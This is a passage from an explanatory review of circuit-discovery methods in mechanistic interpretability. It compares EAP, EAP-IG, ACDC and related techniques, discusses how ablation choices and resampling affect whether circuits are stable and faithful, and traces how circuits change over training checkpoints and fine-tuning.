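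The usual measure of faithfulness was also unstable. It divides by the difference between the model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts, which can be very small on a real question. On three exam questions, it gave circuits scores of 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57. Wu and Barez therefore use a score that stays between 0 and 1 and treats doing better than the model as just as much of an error as doing worse:

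score = 1 − min(|L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(corrupted)|, 1)

A paraphrase of a question sometimes leads to a better circuit than the question itself. The Best-of-N method therefore has a language model write nine paraphrases and runs EAP-IG on the original question and each paraphrase. It tests the ten resulting circuits on the original question and keeps the one with the highest score.

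They tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Best-of-N reached an average score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total. EAP-IG, using only the original question, needed 200,000 edges (51.7%) to reach the same score. Averaging the edge scores over all the paraphrases did not help, perhaps because it lowered the ranks of edges that mattered only for the original wording.

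Choosing the best of ten circuits by the score the study reports is bound to raise that score, and some of the chosen circuits may reproduce the answer by luck. To check this, Wu and Barez compared the circuits for one Mary and John sentence and its nine variants with a circuit for the whole task. Each circuit had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. Wu and Barez call this overlap preliminary support for a shared mechanism.

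They also tested whether a better score makes a circuit more useful. In sentences where GPT-2 small strongly preferred a stereotypical pronoun, they looked for gender-related features in the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten circuits and set those features to zero. The bias started at 0.54 in probability. Zeroing the features from the best circuit reduced it by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the worst, so even the best circuit gave little control over the bias.

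### Which methods do best?

These studies use different tasks, metrics and circuit sizes, so we can't compare their figures directly. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare the methods under the same conditions. The earlier results for Isolating Path Effects came from this benchmark. MIB has four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions split into easy and hard sets. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each example comes with a fixed counterfactual, and part of the test data is private.

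Mueller and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" had come to mean two things, so they measure both. For each method, they plot faithfulness against circuit size. The area under the curve is larger when the method finds components that help the model perform the task. The distance between the curve and a perfect match is smaller when the method finds everything that affects the task, including components that hurt performance. They also trained a model to use a known circuit. They score each method on this model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above one from outside it.

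The table gives some of the results. The first four columns show the distance from the full model, where 0 is best, and the last shows the score for the known circuit, where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | 0.28 |
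| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution for whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended prompts is the best method overall, but its lead is small. Its distance averaged 0.07 across all eleven combinations of task and language model, compared with 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG with blended activations. Choosing edges rather than whole components made a much bigger difference. Including a component brings in all its outgoing edges, so a circuit of components is large even if only a few of those edges matter.

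Exact patching was the best method on the names task in GPT-2 small but did badly in Qwen-2.5, even though EAP is meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately and so misses interactions between edges. The ceiling example shows how changing everything together can give a more useful score. But the learned mask, which also considers many edges at once, did not come first either, so interactions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

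Arad and colleagues found two strategies particularly effective in the 2025 shared task: combining the scores of several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Both strategies reduce noise in existing scores. The leaderboard remains open to new entries.

### What researchers can use off the shelf

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library from Lexsi Labs with 13 search algorithms. Ten belong to the EAP family, and EAP-IG is the recommended default. They tested six of the algorithms on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small and compared each one's top 15 components with 15 heads from the known circuit. The two faithfulness scores differ in what replaces the components outside the circuit.

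| Method | Time in seconds | Known heads found | Faithfulness, corrupted values | Faithfulness, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 66 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 87 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP with an adaptive route between prompts | 140 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 3,322 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Learned mask | 63 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Contextual decomposition | 25 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The times include the evaluation. ACDC took 50 times as long as EAP. Its low scores are partly an artefact of the comparison, because the library must convert ACDC's set of edges into a fixed number of components. Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. It found none of the known heads, and 12 of its top 15 components were MLP layers, yet it scored well on both measures of faithfulness. Evidently, two searches can select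 different components and still reproduce the behaviour.

A more basic obstacle is obtaining matched prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. CircuitKIT can create corrupted versions of a user's own examples, for instance by replacing one person's name with another's. By default it discards pairs with different token counts, because the methods subtract activations position by position. CircuitKIT's learned mask and contextual decomposition methods can run on clean prompts alone.

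### From edges to whole paths

ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning score edges. Accelerated Path Patching tests links between heads, but its result is a list of heads, and CircuitKIT also stores its results as scores for components or neurons. A circuit of edges contains many complete paths, and a reader has to infer which of them carry the effect. As the earlier examples of broken chains showed, two strong edges don't guarantee that anything travels along both. Isolating Path Effects measures complete paths directly, but this takes much more computation.

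*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. Its three-step method starts with edges and then scores whole paths by how regularly they appear.

The first step splits each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts that add up exactly to its output. Because the MLP is nonlinear, Chen and colleagues need a separate "compensation" term to make the parts add up:

mlp(a + x) = mlp(a) + mlp(x) + compensation

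In the earlier two-layer example, f1 outputs 5 when it receives 6 from f0 and 3 directly from x. It would output 2 for the 6 alone and 0 for the 3 alone, so the compensation is 3. This is the interaction between the two inputs, measured from a baseline of zero. The split adds up to the full output only if the sum includes the compensation, which the skill paths leave out.

In the second step, ACDC prunes the graph separately for many small groups of texts. The third step looks for paths that belong to one skill. For induction, each text has two altered versions. One removes the skill but keeps the background, and the other keeps only the last word. The score of a path is

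(number of samples where the path survives only for the original text) / (number of all samples)

and the method keeps paths whose score exceeds a threshold. The score applies to a complete path, but it counts how often ACDC kept all the path's edges. It does not measure how much the output changes when only that path carries a different signal, so a path of individually important edges could score highly without transmitting anything from end to end.

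Chen and colleagues checked the paths by removing them. With the 466 induction paths removed, the model gave its original answer on none of the induction samples, while removing 500 random paths left 29% of the answers intact. The selected paths therefore matter more than random ones, but the test doesn't show that they are specific to induction, because removing the paths for any of the skills studied left at most 8% of the answers intact on every set of samples.

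Chen and colleagues found previous-token paths mostly in layers 0 to 2 and induction paths in layers 0 to 6, while the paths for learning from examples in the prompt reached almost every layer. Of the edges in the induction skill paths, 74% also appeared in the previous-token skill paths, compared with only 19% for the circuits that ACDC found without the extra filtering. The higher overlap fits the older account of induction, in which an induction head depends on a previous-token head. It also suggests that filtering removes edges that have more to do with the particular texts than with the skill. Chen and colleagues have tested only GPT-2 small. The number of model runs in each search grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of parts in each layer.

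## Would a second study find the same paths?

A second study of the same behaviour in a model with the same weights will often report a different set of edges. The disagreement may come from differences in the prompts, ablation, metric or search program. Both sets may also be correct, if the network contains several sets of edges that can each do the task.

Researchers usually measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 100 edges share 72, they contain 128 different edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 72/128, or about 0.56.

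### Different prompts

An edge's effect varies between prompts, partly because of interactions with other components, so its average depends on which prompts the researcher chose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they estimated the effects with EAP.

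They then simulated repeating the study by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, picking prompts at random and allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. Across three tasks and three models, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. They also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, which means much of the instability was among circuits that didn't match the full model well.

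Changing the sentence structure can have a larger effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that require GPT-2 small to choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template. They overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

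In one case, they swapped the circuits of two prompts. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular verb next. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.120 more probability than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it 0.072 more. The first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form 0.224 more probability than the right one.

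The first circuit evidently failed on the second prompt, but this reversal may not mean that it pushed the answer in the wrong direction. Everything outside the circuit carried values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so even a circuit that transmitted nothing would tend to favour the wrong form. In the opposite swap, the second prompt's circuit preserved most of the first prompt's preference, 0.257 out of 0.353.

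Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They hoped that the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues would use the same circuit for every template, but these also used different circuits for different templates.

### Different edges, same computation?

Two circuits with different edges may still compute the answer in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

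The circuits differed between bands, and the ones for rare tokens were larger, but they seemed less specialised than these differences suggested. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped on common tokens, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band also worked when the researchers substituted them into another.

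A test that finds no difference might just be insensitive. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory, depending on a cue. Direct ablations had shown that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the same test detected the difference. The test could still have missed very small differences on the copying task, or differences between token positions.

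The two studies are compatible because one changed how common the tokens were and the other changed the sentence structure. The model can copy rare and common tokens by the same procedure, but a new sentence structure may move the relevant noun and require different attention. Low overlap between the circuits alone can't show that the model computes the answer differently. Researchers also have to run each circuit on the other's prompts, as in the swap with the senators and the teachers. One pair is too few to show how often such transfers fail.

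### Different ablations and metrics

Wang and colleagues reported that their Mary and John circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much this number depends on the test. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
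- which values to insert
- at which token positions to insert them
- whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier studies that they compared had each used a different combination.

Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the circuit's score substantially. Ablating edges only at the token positions the circuit specifies, the method closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position.

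Even the order of averaging and calculating percentages affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages instead gave much higher scores, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

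Wu and colleagues later traced many extreme scores of this kind to division by a number close to zero, as with the exam questions in the previous section. They therefore recommend averaging before dividing. But this lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues pointed out, so a careful study also needs to report the spread of the unnormalised errors.

The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. One Tracr program calculates what proportion of the preceding tokens are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit doesn't need the edge, but it does under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Conmy and colleagues had run search methods with resample ablation and compared the results with a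 correct circuit defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

Researchers must also choose whether to keep only the edges the search selected, or every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A study that searches for edges but tests components can therefore report a high score for a set of edges that would fail on its own.

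### Patches that create unnatural states

Some ablations give unstable results because they put the network into states it never enters on real text. Replacing activations with zeros or random noise can obviously do this, but so can patching in activations from real prompts. Suppose one head writes 5 and another writes −5 on the clean prompt, and the signs are reversed on the corrupted one. A later component that reads their sum always receives 0. If a researcher patches only the first head into the clean run, the sum becomes −10. Each head's value occurs on real text, but the two never occur together, so training did not determine how the later component should respond to their sum.

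The same thing can happen on a larger scale when a faithfulness test replaces everything outside a circuit. The circuit's own components then receive unfamiliar inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether this can make the worse of two circuits look better. They ran four search methods up to 30 times on each of four language tasks, and compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. For each circuit they measured the KL divergence from the full model's output, and also how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts. (On the task of choosing a later year, they counted correct answers instead.)

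With resample ablation, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The average loss in these pairs was only one or two percentage points. Zero ablation was much less reliable. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made random changes to published circuits. For the later-year task, the worse circuit had the better KL score in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation but 53.4% with zero ablation, where the average loss was 25.5 points.

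They then took 100 of the wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough.

The experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit looks better. It is weaker evidence for a remedy, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a restoration that corrects one ranking might make another wrong. The test on new prompts also used resample ablation. When the first score used it too, a wrong ranking meant that two metrics disagreed in an altered network, and neither metric measured how the circuit works when the rest of the network is unaltered.

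### Different search methods

Search programs also contain arbitrary choices. ACDC tests the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shuffled that order between runs on the Mary and John task. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 appeared in every run.

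For methods that learn a mask, the overlap between runs depends on the training objective. The lowest overlap between two Edge Pruning runs was 0.34 when the method had to match the full model's probabilities for every word, but 0.06 when it only had to choose the right one of two names. There are evidently many more ways to choose between two names than to reproduce the whole output.

Méloux and colleagues found similarly low overlaps when they changed the settings of EAP and its variants in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. On the Mary and John task, one variant's circuit had an overlap of 0.07 with the most typical circuit. But the circuits compared had only 3 to 12 edges. Their predictions differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts, so we can learn little about how the model does the task from the differences between them.

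Some of the disagreement comes from errors that a better formula can reduce. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the way from one prompt to the other. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half, where the gradient is 1, and from 1 to 4 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. Its actual contribution is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, but EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. Wu and colleagues use conductance, which multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and gives 1. For each task, they ran both methods on four random sets of 1,000 prompts. The circuits found with conductance overlapped across the four sets at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and their faithfulness was similar.

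### More than one circuit in the same network

If a network contains several circuits for one task, studies may find different ones even with better sampling and formulas. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average.

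Larger networks had more such explanations, and networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique, since any of several circuits may be enough for a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network.

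Chen and colleagues trained a mask to find one circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each produced the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. Without the penalty, the circuits from 20 runs with different random starting points had only 20 edges in common, although they averaged 987 edges each.

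Their results do not establish their conclusion that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. The second circuit can do the task when all other edges are switched off, but what remained of it did not do the task alongside the rest of the network. Either the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit are essential, or the rest of the network interferes.

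The smallest circuit they found raises a similar doubt. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the logits. With everything else set to zero, it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. But head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit difference in the full model. With no query or key signal, the head probably attends equally to every word. It would then read "John" twice and "Mary" once, and lower the score of "John" more. This solves the task, but the head works differently in the full model.

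A network can therefore contain many sets of edges that can do a task, even if it doesn't use them all. Determining how many it uses is harder. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They did find working circuits for each order of the two names separately, which again suggests that the sentence template matters.

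### Testing a circuit statistically

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, evaluated circuits with five statistical tests instead of asking whether a faithfulness score is high enough. Each test begins with a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects if the data would be very unlikely under it. In the first three tests the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a good circuit is one that doesn't lead the researcher to reject the null hypothesis, while in the last two a good circuit is one that does.

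| Test | Null hypothesis | Result that favours the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | Not rejected |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, more than 90% of the time | Not rejected for any edge |
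| Sufficiency | The circuit is closer to the full model than a random circuit is, less than 90% of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit, at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges. Shi and colleagues get them by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges.

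Two circuits from Tracr programs passed the first three tests. A circuit for induction in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The Mary and John circuit and the later-year circuit in GPT-2 small failed all three. Removing about 20% of the edges from the Mary and John circuit, or about 50% from the later-year circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges.

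Passing one of the first three tests is weaker evidence than it seems. A researcher with few prompts will rarely reject anything, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the errors, so a circuit that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

When the necessity test used patched values from matched prompts, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit, for both GPT-2 circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happens because the remaining heads push the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone. The damage from removing a circuit therefore isn't a reliable measure of its quality.

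### What a careful report should state

These results suggest what a study needs to report for others to repeat it and judge its circuit:

- The prompts, including the sentence templates and how the researchers made the corrupted versions, with separate results for each template.
- The ablation, described by all six of Miller and colleagues' choices. If the circuit is a set of edges, the test should ablate edges.
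- The metric, including whether the averaging came before the division, and how much the results varied between prompts.
- The threshold or circuit size, the other search settings, and what happens when they change slightly.
- The uncertainty, from repeating the whole search on resampled prompts.
- Tests on prompts that the search did not use, including new templates, with random circuits of the same size for comparison.

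To estimate the uncertainty, Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the dataset at least 100 times. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8, and their own average was 0.56. When the overlap is low, researchers should test the circuits on each other's prompts, because circuits with different edges may work equally well. If they do, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most of the runs selected.

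## Does a behaviour keep the same paths as training goes on?

Researchers usually search for circuits in a finished model, but developers often keep training models after releasing them. Each update changes the weights, so a path that carries a behaviour in one version may not carry it in the next. To check, researchers repeat the same measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

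Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each. Eleven checkpoints come from the first 512 training steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion.

### Comparing checkpoints

A circuit's components, edges and functions can change separately during training. Suppose head A copies "Mary" to the output at one checkpoint, and head B does so at a later one, guided by the same kind of signal. The components and edges have changed, but the model still finds the answer by copying a name. The circuits at both checkpoints might also contain the same heads but have different edges between them.

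Researchers use the Jaccard index to compare the components and edges in the circuits found at different checkpoints, and other tests to compare what the components do. For example, they can measure how often an attention head promotes the word it attends to, then use path patching to see how much of the effect runs through heads that do this. Low overlap between two checkpoints isn't enough to show that training changed the circuit, because repeated searches on the same weights can also find different circuits.

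Proportions are also unstable at early checkpoints, because the total effect is close to zero. If the measured effect of a path is wrong by 0.1, the proportion is off by 2.5 percentage points when the total effect is 4, but by 200 points when it is 0.05. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, warn that circuits from checkpoints where the model still does a task badly are "generally not meaningful". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, through some 4 trillion tokens. Its accuracy on addition and two multiple-choice tasks stayed near chance for most of the main training stage, so an ablation could do little to lower it.

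With a fixed threshold, a circuit can gain edges during training just because all the effects have grown. Suppose four edges have effects of 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and the researcher keeps the two above 0.10. If training triples every effect, the third edge rises to 0.18 and joins the circuit. The overlap between the two circuits is then only 0.67, even though the relative importance of the edges hasn't changed. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that the number of active attention heads in a model rose from 113 to 423 over training. A rise like that could mean that more heads took part, or that the same heads had larger effects and more of them passed the threshold.

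One way around this is to find the smallest circuit that preserves a set share of the model's performance, which Tigges and colleagues set at 80%. This adjusts for the growth in effects but is unreliable when performance is near zero. Another way is to keep the same number of edges at every checkpoint, but then we can't tell whether the circuit has grown or shrunk.

### Different heads, same function

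Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG, the gradient-based search method, to search for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, choosing a later year, choosing "he" or "she", and making a verb agree with its subject. Models of different sizes tended to learn a task after similar numbers of tokens. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, around when the models learned the Mary and John task.

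The set of heads doing these jobs later changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 (head 6 of layer 4) became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a type that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on. The model's performance stayed steady. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair might help explain this steadiness, but they did not test the idea.

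To check whether the method for solving the Mary and John task had also changed, they used path patching to calculate three percentages at each checkpoint after the circuit had formed:

- how much of all heads' direct effect on the logits comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a repeated word
- how much of the effect on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads
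- how much of the effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads

In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these percentages were generally above 50%, and the first was above 70%. None changed sharply when individual heads swapped roles. The circuit was also similar across model sizes, although the smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads.

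This is good evidence that the same types of head kept producing most of the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stayed the same, because Tigges and colleagues classified the heads again at each checkpoint and some of their tests were loose. For instance, a head needed only an above-average score for induction or duplicate detection, and then a manual check, to count towards the third percentage. A new mechanism could have passed these tests if its heads had similar attention patterns.

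The lists of components in the circuits were less stable from one checkpoint to the next, especially in the two smallest models, although they gradually came to resemble the final circuit. The similarity rose more smoothly when Tigges and colleagues weighted the edges in their comparison. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training.

### The same neurons, a new route

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced such a change at the level of single neurons. The models had to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The study examined one 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter model, each starting from different random weights.

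Every model learned the task early. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the larger model chose correctly for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, and it finished training at 94.8%. At step 2,000, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, head 13.7 was the most important and remained so until the end, with 15.2 as a weaker second channel. None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

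The neurons that process the subject were more stable. The researchers counted a set of neurons as a circuit if it accounted for at least half of the effect both when they ablated the neurons and when they swapped in values from the other sentence. In the larger model, 21 neurons were enough to meet this standard at step 18,000. All 21 had been in the set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the set at the final checkpoint. The sets tended to shrink over training, though not steadily. Two of the smaller models' sets grew again at about the time their training loss suddenly jumped.

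To find out which route each neuron used, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the change while holding one head's value input fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Early in training, the neurons acted mostly through head 15.7. Later their effects were split between heads 15.7 and 13.7, and by the end they went mostly through 13.7. Comparing only the neurons would not have revealed this change.

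In the final model, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and head 13.7. Ablating it removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping its activations between the two sentences produced 83% of the full shift. On sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%. The circuit covers only the route through head 13.7, and the researchers chose some of its neurons by hand.

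### A head can lose its pattern and keep its effect

Attention patterns take less compute to measure than path effects, but they can give the wrong impression of what has changed. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. A head counted as an induction head if it attended at least 50 times as much to the word to be copied as to other positions. The first set of induction heads in each model had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final set. The overlap was low in OLMo 1B because new heads joined, while in the other two models some of the original heads also dropped out.

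Xu then ablated heads that had lost the pattern. In Pythia, removing three of them soon after they formed lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points. Removing the same heads at the end of training, when they attended mostly to the first token of any text, raised accuracy by 0.3 points. In OLMoE, however, removing head 6.1 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points after its induction score had fallen from 156 to 1. It had become a duplicate-token head, which does a preliminary step in induction.

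The evidence for this distinction comes from only a few heads, but the general warning has more support. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compared attention patterns with ablation effects at successive checkpoints of the same three models and concluded that the patterns did not track what the heads did.

### From generalising to memorising

In the Pythia studies, heads changed while the general method appeared to stay the same. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes a case in which the method changes too. In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt to patterns in its input without changing its weights. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, which are tables of the probability that each symbol follows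 the current one.

A network can predict the next symbol in four ways. It can count how often each symbol has appeared in the sequence, or how often each has followed the current symbol. Both of these methods also work on chains that were not in its training data. In the other two, the network identifies which training chain produced the sequence, from the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs, and then uses the transition table it has stored for that chain.

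The strategies appeared in a different order depending on K:

| Number of training chains | Sequence of strategies |
|---|---|
| Below a first threshold | Counts symbols, then memorises the chains |
| Between the two thresholds | Counts symbols, then counts pairs, then memorises |
| Above a second threshold | Counts symbols, then counts pairs indefinitely |

Gibson and colleagues traced a circuit for each strategy by replacing the signal on one edge at a time with its average and measuring the change in the prediction. When the network counts symbols, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence and the first MLP layer turns the result into a prediction. When it counts pairs, it uses an induction circuit. When it memorises using pairs, the first attention layer attends to the previous symbol, as it does for induction, but the second attention layer averages over the sequence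 to build a summary of the chain. The network then uses this summary to retrieve the right probabilities.

Between the two thresholds, the network's predictions on the training chains keep improving while it loses the ability to handle new chains. A researcher who tested only the training chains would not notice that another circuit was replacing the induction circuit. The paths a network uses, and even its method, can therefore change while its performance holds steady or improves. The experiment used tiny networks and artificial data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

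Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, makes the related claim that a model generalises better when it uses a consistent circuit across different versions of a task. Sun compares different inputs at a single checkpoint rather than comparing successive checkpoints. Sun scores each edge by the average change in performance from ablating it, and measures stability as the rank correlation between the scores on two versions of the task.

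Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. The circuits fell into roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers doesn't change the sum. This correlation fits Sun's claim, but some problems may simply be harder for the model, which could cause both the errors and the different edge scores.

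Sun's measure could also help compare checkpoints. Multiplying every edge's effect by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the measure avoids the problem with fixed thresholds. But a model has many edges with almost no effect, and noise would largely determine their order.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read which object is in each of seven boxes and had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The team used path patching and then pruning to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then tested the same heads in the other models while mean-ablating every other head.

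| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
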